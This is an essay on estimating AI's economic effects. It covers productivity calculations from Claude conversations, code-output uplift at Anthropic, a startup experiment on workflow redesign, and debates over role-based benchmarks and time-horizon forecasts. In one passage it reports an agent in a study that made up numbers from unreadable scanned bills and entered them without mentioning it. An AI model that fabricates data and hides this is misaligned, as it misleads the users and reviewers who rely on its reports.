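The same difficulty affects estimates for whole economies. In Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), Tamkin and McCrory had Claude estimate how long each task in 100,000 conversations would have taken a professional without AI and how long the user had spent on it with AI. By these estimates, the average task would have taken about 90 minutes, and AI cut the time by about 80%.

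Tamkin and McCrory matched these tasks to O\*NET and weighted each by its share of the working week and its occupation's share of American wages. To add up the savings they used *Hulten's theorem*, which economists use to work out how improvements in parts of an economy affect the whole:

gain ≈ Σ share of work × ln(time without AI / time with AI)

In METR's summary of the calculation, people regularly use Claude for tasks that make up about 11% of work by wages, so the gain is roughly 0.11 × ln 5, or 0.18. Spread over ten years, this gives Tamkin and McCrory's headline figure of an extra 1.8 percentage points a year, which would roughly double the recent growth rate of American labour productivity. They assume that the whole economy adopts AI within the decade and that the models don't improve.

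Hulten's theorem is accurate for small improvements, but a fivefold speedup is large. Using the theorem here assumes that people spend the same share of their time on a task however fast it becomes. Cunningham's draft shows how much the result depends on that assumption. In the table, AI gives a fivefold speedup to work that takes up a tenth of people's time. The *elasticity of substitution* measures how readily people shift towards the kind of work that AI has sped up.

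| Elasticity of substitution | Output gain if the tenth was measured before AI | Output gain if the tenth was measured after AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (people need both kinds of work in fixed proportions) | 8.7% | 40.0% |
| 0.5 | 12.0% | 26.2% |
| 1 (shares of time stay the same) | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| 2 (people shift strongly towards the faster work) | 40.0% | 8.7% |

The columns run in opposite directions because work that takes a tenth of people's time now could have taken much less or much more before AI sped it up. If people shift readily towards faster work, it must have been a tiny part of their work before, like gold in the earlier example. If they need both kinds of work in fixed proportions, it must have filled about a third of their time, and speeding it up has saved them a lot of time. An evaluator who knows the share both before and after AI can work out the elasticity, and from that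 the gain.

METR thinks Tamkin and McCrory's estimate is probably too high, even though their use of pre-AI weights might be expected to make it too low. An O\*NET task covers many different pieces of work, and people choose which of them to bring to Claude. Suppose a secretary spends ten hours a week preparing documents. Five hours go to routine letters, which Claude makes five times as fast to write, and five go to reports that depend on talking to colleagues, where Claude doesn't help. Only the letters appear in the conversations, so the estimate applies the fivefold speedup to all ten hours and cuts them to two, when the old work still takes six.

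METR adds that if people shift enough within such a group of tasks, the speedup in the conversations can be arbitrarily large while the gain in value is arbitrarily small. Tamkin and McCrory acknowledge that people probably choose the tasks where they expect Claude to help most. They also couldn't see the time users spent checking or finishing the work after the chat ended. Randomised trials have typically found smaller time savings, from 56% down to 14%, and in some cases the work took longer, though many tested older models.

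The time estimates are rough. On 1,000 software tasks with recorded working times, the rank correlation between Claude's estimates and the actual times was 0.44. The developers' estimates did only slightly better, at 0.50, although the developers knew the code and Claude had only a title and a description.

In January 2026 Anthropic revised the figure using a sample of a million conversations and a million records from business users. Multiplying each time saving by Claude's success rate lowered the gain from 1.8 to 1.2 percentage points a year for the conversations, and to 1.0 for the business records. Without that adjustment, an elasticity of 0.5 gave 0.7 to 0.9 points and an elasticity of 1.5 gave 2.2 to 2.6. The result also depends on which tasks are counted as ones people use Claude for. Including tasks with as few as 15 of the million conversations gave a gain of roughly five points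 a year.

None of these revisions answers METR's objection, because they let people shift between O\*NET tasks but still assume that everything within a task speeds up equally. They also keep the pre-AI division of work. Tamkin and McCrory acknowledge that their method can't predict how or when firms will reorganise production around AI.

### Eight times as much code

Anthropic's engineers have changed how they work more than most people have. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day to the company's codebase as in 2024, but called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026) tried to work out what the figure implies for a researcher's total output, in a note on METR's website that some colleagues disagreed with.

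The simplest version of the calculation has the same form as METR's example of the engineer. If M is the growth in code output and β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI, then:

researcher uplift = M^β

Kwa sets β to one half, roughly the median answer from people he asked, so the uplift is the square root of 8, or about 2.8. The engineer's code output grew by factors of two and five, and taking square roots gives the same gains of 41% and 124% as before. The method is appealing because it estimates value directly, without asking anyone how long a task would have taken.

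The calculation assumes that each line of code is as useful as before and that researchers divide their time well. It also assumes that AI does not speed up work other than coding. If AI made that other work 1.3 times as fast, the uplift would be 3.2.

The formula also assumes an elasticity of one between code and other work, but this matters little. With an elasticity of 0.5, researchers would now spend only 17% of their time coding, and an eightfold rise in output would mean that they code 23 times as fast, for an uplift of 2.75. With an elasticity of 2, they would spend 83% of their time coding and be 4.8 times as fast, for an uplift of 2.91. Anthropic could find out which elasticity is closer to the truth by recording how its researchers spend their time.

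The share of time spent coding before AI matters much more. The simple formula gives an uplift of about 1.9 if that share was 30% and about 4.3 if it was 70%. Kwa acknowledges substantial uncertainty about the share but keeps it at one half throughout.

Some code also matters more than other code, and AI probably speeds up the less important kind more. Allowing for this lowers Kwa's range to between 2.3 and 2.7. He then considers three objections that could bring the uplift below 2:

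- *AI may write wordier code.* In METR's 2025 trial, developers who could use AI wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task. Dividing by a middle value of 1.83 leaves 4.4 times as much code and an uplift of about 1.8 to 2.1. Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much of the recent growth, because output per person rose from 2.5 to 8 times the old level after AI was already writing most of the code.
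- *Much of the new code may be of little use.* Staff at METR now build things like a diagram of how all the tasks in a project depend on one another, which they would never have written by hand. These are Cadillac tasks, and a count of lines gives them full credit.
- *Researchers may spend their time badly.* Coding with AI is fun, so people may do more of it than their research needs.

Kwa considers it unlikely that these effects are large enough together, and settles on an uplift of about 2.5. His colleague Nate Rush gives the objections more weight. Rush suggests that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5 times, and the square-root formula then gives an uplift of only about 1.6. The published data can't settle the disagreement, since nobody outside Anthropic can check how useful the extra code is. Even an accurate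 figure would not give the company's overall pace, which also depends on computing power. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines that pace directly.

In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. Those projects are the old tasks, so if the answers were accurate, the uplift in value would be at least fourfold, well above Kwa's estimate. Anthropic expects that the true figure was somewhat lower. METR suspects that people answering such polls think of the work they do now, which would include the Cadillac tasks.

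## Do organisations that redesign work get more from the same AI?

The best evidence so far that redesigning work pays comes from an experiment with 515 startups. Kim, Kim and Koning (2026) gave two groups of startups the same AI and showed only one group how other companies had reorganised around it. *Mapping AI into Production* reports that the startups that saw the examples had 1.9 times the revenue of the others. This design helps separate what the AI contributes from how people organise their work around it, which surveys of AI users can't easily do. However, the most successful startups account for much of the gain, and the evidence from established firms is more mixed.

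### An experiment with 515 startups

The startups were taking part in the AI Founder Sprint, an online training programme at the business school INSEAD. The median team had four people, according to Nielsen's *Redesigning Workflows for AI*. Buteau's *AI adoption fails when firms cannot map it to work* reports that about half had launched a product and about a third had revenue. Every startup received roughly $25,000 worth of AI credits and tools, and three hours of technical training a week on subjects such as agentic workflows.

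The two groups differed mainly in what they learned in a weekly one-hour workshop. The 260 startups in the control group learned standard methods for new companies, such as how to describe their ideal customer and test an idea. The 255 in the treatment group studied companies that had reorganised around AI, with diagrams of how those companies worked before and after the change.

One of these companies, FazeShift, automates the collection of unpaid invoices. This normally takes eight steps, with clerks copying data between a spreadsheet, an accounting program and a bank's website. If a firm only gave clerks an AI tool that drafts emails, they would still do all the copying. FazeShift's AI runs the whole sequence, and people deal only with the cases it flags. At Gamma, which makes presentation software, one product manager can now release features that used to need a whole team. This created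 the new task of designing tests to check that the AI's changes improved the product.

| Outcome | Treatment group compared with control | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| AI uses found | 8.8 against 6.1, or 44% more | Uses that founders reported, after reviewers removed duplicates |
| Tasks completed | 12% more | Founders' weekly reports |
| Customers | 11 percentage points (18%) more likely to have them | Whether the startup had customers |
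| Revenue | 1.9 times as high | Revenue during the programme |
| Outside investment sought | 39.5% lower, or about $220,000 less | How much founders expected to need |
| Demand for staff | No change | Jobs founders expected to fill |

The extra tasks were almost all internal, such as building products and financial models. Treated founders did no more sales work and held no more investor meetings than the others. *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, describes one treated startup that built a chain of AI steps to classify work, check compliance and price bids. The startup had no technical staff. During the programme, it went from no revenue to $40,000 from four customers.

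Both groups had access to the same models, so the models' GDPval scores or time horizons could not have predicted the difference between the groups.

### How much the revenue figure shows

The researchers randomly assigned workshops, and each founder then decided what to change. The experiment therefore doesn't establish Nielsen's claim that startups that redesigned their workflows earned 90% more than startups that used AI mainly to speed up single tasks. If many treated founders ignored the examples, or many control founders reorganised without them, reorganising may be worth more than the figure suggests.

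The workshops could also have raised revenue in ways that had little to do with AI. Ranger, one of the example companies, began by testing other firms' software by hand and charged for it from the first day. It automated the work later, once the founder knew which parts were routine. A founder who copied only the first step would earn money sooner without using any AI. The researchers also say in the trial's advance registration, *AI and Early Stage Venture Formation* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2025), that the workshops encouraged founders to put AI into their products, which is different from reorganising their own work.

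Buteau cites an estimate from the paper that each additional AI use raised revenue by 26%. This is essentially the same result in another form, because the treated startups found 2.7 more uses and 1.26 to the power of 2.7 is about 1.9. The estimate is right only if the workshops affected revenue solely by increasing the number of uses, and Ranger's example shows why they might also have affected it in other ways.

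Revenue gains were largest among startups at or above the 90th percentile. When most firms earn very little, a few can change the average a lot. As an illustration, suppose each group has 100 startups. In the control group, ten earn $40,000 each and the other 90 earn $2,000 each, a total of $580,000. If the top ten in the treatment group earn $92,000 each and the other 90 still earn $2,000, the total is $1.1 million, or 1.9 times as much, even though nine in ten startups gained nothing. The real pattern was less extreme, since Buteau reports some benefit at all levels.

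The blogger thinkingaides noticed in *The Mapping Problem* that one of the paper's charts shows 48.1% of startups in the control group and 46.6% in the treatment group with any revenue. Only about a third had revenue at the start, so these figures probably come from the end of the programme. If so, the workshops didn't help more startups begin earning, and the extra revenue came from startups that earned larger amounts. The abstract gives no margin of error for the revenue ratio, and the margin is probably wide because earnings were so uneven.

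The increase in AI uses is more reliable because the researchers had registered it as a main outcome, along with an index of progress and each firm's survival six months later. Revenue was only a secondary outcome. However, treated founders had spent weeks hearing about uses of AI and may simply have become better at naming them. Trivial uses, such as drafting an application to a startup programme, also counted as much as any other.

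The lower demand for investment is based on what founders said they would need, which works out to about $560,000 on average for control founders and $340,000 for treated founders. The treated founders may have found a cheaper way to grow. But Ranger's story was partly about postponing outside investment, so some of them may have been repeating what they had just learned.

Only 1.6% of the startups dropped out of the experiment, and the workshops helped founders with and without technical backgrounds about equally. These strengths make it good evidence that firms with the same AI can get different results because some know better where to use it. It is much weaker evidence that a typical firm would nearly double its revenue by redesigning its work.

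The researchers didn't measure the quality of the startups' work or how often it had errors, as thinkingaides points out. One startup used an agent as a clinical affairs specialist to write trial plans, apparently without an expert to check them. If an agent misread the regulator's guidance, the mistake might surface long after a ten-week programme had counted the plan as a finished task.

### Firms built around AI

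A ten-week experiment can't show how several years of building around AI change a company. *AI-Native Firms* (Kim and Koning, 2026) compares AI-native firms, which have built their product, internal work or both around AI, with other startups of the same industry and generation. The sample comes from the startup programme Y Combinator and from American startups that first raised venture capital between 2020 and 2024.

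The AI-native firms had 25% fewer employees than other startups. Their shares of managers and entry-level workers were each about 15% lower, and their share of engineers was 13% higher. They also had fewer levels of hierarchy. Investors valued the two kinds of firm about equally, so the AI-native firms were worth roughly a third more per employee (1 / 0.75).

This comparison can't show that building around AI caused the difference, because founders chose which kind of firm to start. AI-native firms also hire more senior people, more graduates of elite universities and more people in Silicon Valley, according to The Next Web's *AI-native startups hire fewer juniors and more elites, Harvard study finds*. A team like that might stay small and attract investors without any AI. Enthusiasm for AI may also have raised valuations, which reflect what investors expect. The sample leaves out founders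 who tried to build around AI and never raised money.

Kim and Koning distinguish two ways AI could let a firm manage with fewer people. In the *product channel*, AI is part of what the firm sells, such as when a software company sells claims agents to insurers. In the *process channel*, AI changes how the firm's own staff work, such as when an insurer uses agents to assess claims.

The researchers' results suggest that smaller staffs are linked mainly to AI in firms' products. Firms with AI in their products have about ten fewer employees than comparable firms, according to HRD's *Will AI-native firms require fewer workers?*. AI-native firms also name tools such as the code editor Cursor in their job adverts about 2.6 times as often as non-AI firms, but naming these tools doesn't predict a smaller staff once the researchers account for other differences.

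That is weak evidence against redesigning internal work, because an advert that mentions Cursor shows only that the firm's engineers use it, perhaps within an ordinary process. A more direct test would compare firms that changed their hand-offs and checks with firms that adopted the same tools and changed nothing else.

An AI product sold by one firm can also change its customers' workflows. FazeShift does invoicing and collections with a team of ten, where a conventional supplier would typically need many more people. The AI in its product also replaces a process that its customers' clerks used to run. An evaluator who measured only FazeShift's headcount would miss any time its customers save and any time they spend on flagged cases.

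Colaiacovo and Koning (2026) studied 199 founders of North American technology startups. In *AI delegation is a management choice not a capability test*, Buteau reports that the founders varied a lot in what they delegated to AI, even among those who used it heavily. A test score can show that an agent can do a piece of work, but someone still has to decide whether to delegate that work and whether to change the workflow or hire fewer people as a result.

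### Established firms

Kim, Kim and Koning acknowledge that their result may not carry over to established companies. A team of four can change how it works over a weekend, but an established company has old software, several layers of approval and customers who expect nothing to go wrong during the change. Data on American manufacturers suggest that the transition can be costly.

McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) worked with the US Census Bureau to study manufacturers in 2017 and 2021, before modern AI agents existed. Firms that adopted AI in production became less productive and less profitable at first. They held more half-finished goods, invested more in robots and cut staff. Gains came later, a pattern known as the productivity J-curve. The early losses fell mainly on older firms and were smaller in firms with a growth strategy.

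Older firms struggled in particular to keep up routine management, such as tracking performance indicators and production targets, according to MIT Sloan's account of the research. An insurer that rebuilds its claims process could have the same trouble. Its old weekly report might count the forms each clerk has finished, which means little once agents handle the forms, and the insurer might take months to work out what to count instead.

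An established firm that repeated the startup experiment might therefore record a loss after ten weeks. If it then went back to its old process, that would be weak evidence against redesign, because the early disruption might not have ended. Large firms in the 1990s took five to seven years to get the full benefit of computers, longer than most managers would wait.

Some established firms have gained from AI without an obvious reorganisation. In experiments with software developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a large manufacturing company, Cui and colleagues (2025) tested AI tools rather than a new way of organising the firms. Less experienced developers adopted the tools more readily and had larger productivity gains, according to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025). The same review warns that differences in tasks, tools and working practices make it hard to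 measure anything beyond speed or the number of tasks completed, so the developers' gains may not have reached the firms' profits.

In a much larger study, *Generative AI and Entrepreneurship*, Gupta, Qian and colleagues (2026) followed 94,789 American startups founded between 2018 and 2021. They worked out what share of each firm's tasks generative AI could affect, based on the jobs it had just before ChatGPT's release, and compared firms with more and less exposure.

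Employment in a fully exposed startup fell by 8% relative to an unexposed one. Average exposure was 31%, with a standard deviation of ten percentage points, so few firms were near either extreme. If the effect is proportional, employment would fall by only about 0.8% more in a firm with ten points more exposure. More exposed firms also contributed more code to GitHub and were more likely to reach the top quarter for sales.

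These firms didn't start out AI-native, and the researchers found that a switch to AI products didn't explain the results. Their workflows may still have changed. The people who stayed took on tasks from those who left, and senior employees became a larger share of staff, so roles changed even if nobody planned a redesign. Gupta and colleagues measured exposure to AI, so they can't say how much of the gain came from the tools and how much from the change in roles.

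In the larger study, job cuts were largest where founders had coding experience or a computer science degree. In the startup experiment, technical background made little difference. The results may differ because every founder in the experiment received technical training, while founders in the larger study had to work out for themselves what AI could do.

Access to AI without such support can have very uneven results. Researchers in Kenya gave small-business owners a GPT-4-based adviser through WhatsApp. *AI and jobs* reports no clear effect on average among 640 entrepreneurs. Revenue rose by about 15% for those who had been doing well and fell by about 8% for those who had been doing badly. The trial shows that a capable model can leave a business worse off when its owner uses it badly, although it didn't involve redesigning anything, and open-ended business advice is very different from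 automating invoices.

### People and agents on the same tasks

Studies of whole firms show little about which changes to the work made a difference. For *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang and colleagues instead recorded 48 freelancers and four AI agents doing 16 individual tasks, such as matching invoices, checking attendance records and designing a logo. Three people did each task, using whatever software they preferred. The agents, all from 2025, were ChatGPT Agent, Manus and two versions of the programming agent OpenHands.

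The agents mostly went through the same stages as people, in the same order. The agents that finished a task shared about 84% of their steps with people who worked without AI. Agents and people differed mainly in their tools. The agents wrote code about 94% of the time, even to draw a logo.

On tasks that both agents and people completed, agents took 88% less time. A task cost $0.94 or $2.39 with OpenHands, depending on the model, and $24.79 with a freelancer, although the agents' figures exclude the cost of human checking. But the agents' average success rate was 47%, compared with 85% for people. One agent couldn't read some scanned bills, so it made up plausible numbers and put them in a spreadsheet without mentioning it. Developers have since replaced these models, so the success rates are weak evidence about current agents.

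Some of the failures had more to do with the setting than with the work itself. Several agents got stuck looking for files in an online storage system and never reached the analysis. Manus failed one such task alone, but when a person fetched the files, it did the analysis correctly and 68.7% faster than a person working alone. The task was chosen because Manus had failed it, so this demonstration can't show how often such a change would help.

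Copying the human process more closely helped in another case. An agent had failed to read scanned bills. The researchers then gave it a description of how a person did the task, looking at each bill in turn and collecting the numbers at the end, and it extracted the data correctly. An existing workflow can contain knowledge about how to avoid mistakes, which a firm may lose if it starts from nothing. A similar description didn't help with the storage system, where the agent probably knew what to do but couldn't work the interface.

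The freelancers could use AI too, and about a quarter of their workflows involved it. People who used AI for particular steps worked 24.3% faster than people who didn't use it. Those who handed AI the whole task were 17.7% slower, because they spent time reviewing and debugging its output. They had also changed their way of working the most, with only 40% of their steps matching those of people without AI, compared with 77% for people who used AI for particular steps.

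This is a reason not to assume that a bigger change to the workflow brings a bigger gain, but there is little evidence for the slowdown. A quarter of the 48 workflows is about 12, and three-quarters of those used AI only for particular steps, so only about three people automated a whole task. They weren't randomly assigned to do so, and Wang and colleagues suggest they may have been less skilled to begin with.

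They were also improvising a process for a job they would do once. An insurer that settles 10,000 claims a year can spend weeks building a check for invented numbers because it will use the check on every claim, whereas a freelancer with one spreadsheet to deliver has to read it line by line.

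## What is the case for keeping human roles as the yardstick?

Redesigning work has helped some firms a lot and others not at all, so a test that assumes a redesign rests on an uncertain premise. Defenders of human roles prefer to measure agents against existing work because it gives them a stable yardstick and most employers will keep dividing work into jobs for years. Some add that a sufficiently general agent could take over a job as it stands, which would make redesign unnecessary. These are good reasons to keep testing agents on human work, but weaker reasons to forecast economic effects from the scores, because those effects have so far been much smaller than one would expect from the scores.

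### A scale that outlasts the models

Most benchmarks cover one field and a narrow range of difficulty, so within a few years every good model scores close to the maximum. In the September 2025 AXRP interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, METR's Rein explains that researchers could then compare old and new tests only by rough judgement. Measuring tasks by how long they take people puts the tests on one scale. GPT-2, released in 2019, could identify which of several files probably held a password, which takes a person a few seconds. Models of roughly GPT-4's generation could write a short script to process a table, which takes an experienced data scientist a few minutes. The hardest tasks at the time of the interview took people six to ten hours.

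Rein also thinks the time a task takes people captures something that increasingly hard exam questions miss. Models could already solve International Mathematical Olympiad problems but often failed at errands only slightly harder than booking a flight. METR times people who already have the relevant expertise, so the measure mostly leaves out how rare that expertise is and is closer to a count of the actions a task requires. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, objected that multiplying 67 by 34 by hand and solving a simple differential equation take about the same time for people who know how, though the second seems harder. Rein didn't claim to have settled the question.

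Economists like measuring work in human hours because hours convert into money. An agent that replaces 1,000 hours of a clerk's work at $30 an hour saves up to $30,000, before the cost of running and checking it. Nobody can put a price on a benchmark score of 71. But the conversion is imprecise. METR notes that on SWE-Lancer, an OpenAI benchmark of paid software jobs, models were no more likely to succeed at cheap jobs than at expensive ones, although price should roughly follow an engineer's hours. The time a job takes also depends on who does it. When METR gave outside contractors some jobs its own staff had done, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long, so a task that takes a contractor two hours might take an insider between 7 and 24 minutes.

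Human times are also harder to use as a yardstick for long tasks. By January 2026, METR had measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025) suggests that human durations may stop being meaningful beyond some length. People sleep, take breaks and split projects among colleagues, so they cut their work into pieces that fit a day, a week or a quarter. A month-long task therefore partly reflects how people organise their work, which a redesign would change.

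An evaluator can measure in human time without fixing how people work. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and gave each person eight hours of active work to make the same model-training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Participants could presumably divide the work with the model however they liked. A pilot with one task provides little evidence about the models, but its design shows that comparability is a stronger argument for human units and fixed tasks than for existing roles.

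### The drop-in remote worker

A bolder defence of role tests rests on the idea that agents will eventually fit human jobs as well as people do. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, set out this idea in 2024 in *From GPT-4 to AGI*. He compared GPT-4 to a clever new employee who arrived five minutes ago and has not read the company's documents or met the team. To become a *drop-in remote worker*, he wrote, a model would need to learn that background, work on a problem for weeks instead of minutes, and use a computer as a person does. An employer could then add it to the team's message channels and give it projects like any other new hire.

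Aschenbrenner expected the drop-in worker to produce an economic "sonic boom". Firms must do a lot of tedious work to change workflows and connect systems before weaker models create much value, while the drop-in worker would need very little. If it arrives before firms finish that work, many can skip it, and the value they get from AI will jump. On this view, a test of the clerk's job shows how close the jump is, while a test of a redesigned claims office measures a stage that the insurer may never reach.

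Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, reaches a similar conclusion but is much more sceptical of the models of the time. Patel borrows Steven Byrnes's point that skilled immigrants join an economy at once, without anyone rebuilding its firms for them. A human-like AI should be even easier to take on, because it could read all of a company's messages and files in minutes, and an employer that had vetted one copy would know what to expect from the next. Patel therefore dismisses slow adoption as an excuse for models that lack the abilities most jobs need, above all learning on the job. A biologist, for example, learns to recognise a type of immune cell in slides prepared the way one particular laboratory prepares them. Training a model separately for each such small task would cost more than it saved.

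The drop-in worker does not exist yet by Patel's own standard. Agents now use computers and complete some week-long tasks, but none of the models Hong tried at Epoch AI was good enough to count as an employee.

In a 2026 conference keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Arvind Narayanan replied to the drop-in argument with the history of electric motors in factories built for steam. That history is a good warning about today's agents but a weaker one about the agent Patel imagines, which could adapt to a job in ways a motor could not.

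Other critics object that imitating jobs wastes the technology even if it works. Companies design jobs around what one person can know and do in a day. An insurer can run 500 copies of an agent the week after a storm and none the following week, and each copy can read the whole claims history, so there is little reason to give any of them a clerk's duties. Defenders of role-based tests can answer that companies may still replace workers before they redesign workflows. Managers budget by job, and an agent that fills one saves a salary immediately, which can fund a later redesign. Role-based tests would then help predict when replacement begins, but not how much the redesign is worth.

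Some evidence comes from firms that already worked remotely. UCLA Anderson Review's *Your Remote Job May Help AI Replace You* describes a working paper in which Gregor Schubert finds that companies that embraced remote work early are adopting AI faster than their peers and relying less on new remote hires. This fits the drop-in argument, because remote employees already work through messages and shared files that an agent can use. But it fits the opposite view equally well, because those companies had reorganised their communication during the pandemic, before agents arrived. They may also just adopt any new technology faster.

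### Why employers may keep human roles for years

Even a very capable agent can't be sued or lose its licence, so someone has to answer for its mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, expect liability law and industry rules to keep people in charge of important work, and want governments to strengthen those rules. If they are right, most agents will work inside or alongside existing jobs for years, and tests built from those jobs will reflect how people use agents.

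Software is a hard test for this view, because AI is furthest along there and few rules restrict it. Narayanan and Kapoor divide an engineer's work into deciding what to build, writing it, and delivering it, which includes testing, maintenance and taking responsibility. They argue that AI has shortened only the writing. In a study of 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub, AI agents led to eight times as many lines of code but only 30% more releases.

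Developers would get a 30% gain if writing code had taken 23% of their time and now took none (1 / 0.77 = 1.3). Older studies put that share between 9% and 61%, which would allow a gain of 10% to 156%. The numbers are therefore compatible with Narayanan and Kapoor's account but are only a weak test of it.

Employment has also changed slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor cite Federal Reserve economists who find that the number of American software engineering jobs is still growing, but about three percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI. New York added a box to its mass-layoff notices that companies tick if AI played a part. By late May 2026, one company had ticked it, for 46 of about 25,000 workers. But companies may not be candid on such a form, and a three-point slowdown lasting five years would leave the profession about 14% smaller than it would otherwise have been.

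However, a job can keep its title while its contents change. Narayanan and Kapoor expect software engineers to become something like crane operators, who control a machine that does the heavy lifting. A test based on what engineers did in 2022 would focus on writing code, which agents have largely taken over, and would miss the supervision that now fills an engineer's day. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that once AI can make a kind of decision, people move on to higher-level decisions. That makes their forecast hard to refute, because any decision an agent learns to make no longer counts as part of the human's role.

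Some jobs disappear without anyone automating them. Automation eliminated just one of the 270 occupations in the 1950 American census, the elevator operator, but new technology made others obsolete, including the telegraph operator. An evaluator in 1950 who tested machines on sending telegrams would have learned little about when telegraph operators would lose their jobs, because they lost them when customers no longer needed telegrams.

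### The designer's share of the score

Testing agents in an existing job at least spares the evaluator from choosing a new process, when nobody yet knows which is best. In the keynote, Narayanan suggested that cheap code might lead companies to write their own software instead of buying it, but stressed that this was a guess. If an evaluator builds a claims office with seven agents and it performs badly, the fault may lie with the models or with the decision to use seven. Two evaluators could also put the same model into different offices and get scores that no one can compare.

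Role tests have a milder form of the same problem, since someone still has to set up the agent. Aschenbrenner reports that GPT-4 alone solved about 2% of the problems in SWE-bench, a set of real software faults, while the scaffold of a coding agent called Devin raised that to 14–23%. These figures are old, but they show how much a designer can add even when the tasks come straight from a human job. The role test has the advantage that its tasks and standard stay the same while engineers look for a better scaffold. Evaluators of redesigned offices could get part of that advantage by keeping the incoming claims and the standard for the output constant.

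### How far the trend can carry a forecast

A stable scale also lets forecasters draw a trend line. METR compared straight-line, exponential and hyperbolic curves for models released between 2019 and March 2025, and the exponential fitted much better than the others. METR doesn't fit an S-shaped curve, because growth has not slowed and tiny differences in the data would greatly change the estimated ceiling. For the same reason, a smooth trend so far can't be used to predict when growth might level off.

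The trend also depends on the tasks used to measure it. Ho (2025), in *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, relays Tamay Besiroglu's example that if researchers had measured time horizons on chess, they would have concluded that computers of the early 1990s could do work lasting hours or days. The conversion from chess ratings to hours is speculative, but the general point holds. METR says its trend is somewhat sensitive to the mix of tasks.

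*Thoughts by a non-economist* argues that the slope of the trend is more trustworthy than its level. Agents pay a "messiness tax" when they move from tests to real work, and that tax may be a constant factor. If the horizon on real work is always c times the benchmark horizon, where c is less than 1, real work lags behind by a fixed delay:

delay = doubling time × log₂(1/c)

In Naam's comparison, OpenAI's internal work lagged the benchmarks by a factor of 33, or about five doublings. That figure is shaky, but if it is right, the delay is about 18 months if horizons double every 3.6 months and almost three years if they double every seven months.

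The forecast is very different if messiness also slows the trend. If horizons double every 3.6 months on benchmarks but every 7.2 months on real work, the ratio between them doubles every 7.2 months. In the comments on Ho's essay, METR's Thomas Kwa predicted that tests closer to economic value would be harder by a constant factor and improve at a similar rate, while another reader expected slower improvement. Repeated tests on the same firm's real work would settle the question, but few exist so far.

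To get from horizons to jobs, a forecaster also needs to know how much work there is of each length. *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* tries the rough assumption that the share of an occupation's tasks taking longer than T is proportional to 1/T, so each doubling of the horizon halves the work that remains. With a doubling time of six months, AI would go from doing half of an occupation's tasks to doing 97% in two years. The essay calls this extremely aggressive, because it ignores the time firms take to adopt AI and automation has historically spread at a slow, steady rate.

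### High scores and modest effects

When Ho wrote in May 2025, the best agents could complete roughly hour-long tasks half the time. Most emails take much less than an hour, yet people were still writing them. Ho explained that the tests mostly covered software, that a 50% success rate is too low for most work, and that real tasks need context that agents are given in tests but often lack at work. A reply about an unfinished project, for instance, depends on earlier conversations and on what the writer wants. An agent could get that information only if someone recorded much of what people say to each other at work. Ho also calculated that an agent with a 50% success rate on one-hour tasks would reach 99% only on tasks that take less than a minute, though this extrapolates the fitted curve well beyond the data.

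The puzzle has become harder to explain because the longest horizons have grown about 40-fold, to roughly a working week, while developers on GitHub release only 30% more software. Some effects may be larger. According to Newsroom America, METR's November study suggests that AI may be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. There are four possible explanations, and they lead to different predictions.

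| Explanation | What it predicts | Evidence that fits |
|---|---|---|
| The tests are too tidy | Agents do worse when the task is vague or people judge the result, even if they work alone | METR's staff found none of the evaluations that models designed useful |
| The tests leave out organisational difficulty | Agents do well with complete files and authority, and badly when they must get these from colleagues | Firms that worked remotely early are adopting AI faster |
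| Firms reorganise slowly | Firms with the same models get different gains, which keep growing even if models stop improving | Startups that saw how others had reorganised earned 1.9 times as much |
| Most work was never in the tests | Gains are large in the tested work and small elsewhere, so total output moves little | Eight times as much code, 30% more releases |

No single explanation covers all of these results. The startups in the revenue experiment had the same models, so tidy tests can't explain why one group earned more. Epoch's staff were judging finished products, so slow reorganisation can't explain why they rejected the models' work.

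There is fairly direct evidence that tidy tests overstate what agents can do. METR found that agents score substantially lower when people judge the whole result than when an automatic scorer grades their work. In the November update, models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Employers care about consistency too, which most tests don't measure. Narayanan's team found that agents' accuracy rose sharply over about two years, while their reliability, which includes getting the same result every time, rose by only five or ten percentage points.

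The fourth explanation depends on simple arithmetic. *Thoughts by a non-economist* uses a simplified model by the economist Jones, in which ρ is the share of tasks that AI can't do and λ is how many times faster it does the rest:

productivity gain = 1 / (ρ + (1 − ρ)/λ)

If AI does half the tasks ten times as fast, productivity rises by a factor of 1.8. If it does them instantly, the factor is only 2. Raising scores on tasks that agents already do well therefore adds little to productivity. Extending AI to new tasks adds much more. If it does nine tenths of the tasks ten times as fast, the factor is 5.3. The same arithmetic limits what one industry can contribute. Software is about 2% of the American economy, so automating all of it would raise GDP by about 2%, unless better software also helped other industries. A forecaster who believes this explanation should expect small effects for some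 time and then larger ones, without any break in the trend of the scores.

The deepest disagreement is about what would happen if models stopped improving today. Narayanan and Kapoor regard slow diffusion as normal, and the Carnegie Endowment places them with Acemoglu among "the patient" in the debate about AI and jobs. Narayanan thinks the economic potential is already there, and that firms will realise it over a couple of decades as they connect systems, write down professional knowledge and change regulations. Patel would expect much less from frozen models because he thinks missing abilities hold them back. Researchers could test this by following firms that keep using one older model for several years. If the firms' gains keep growing, reorganisation matters a great deal.

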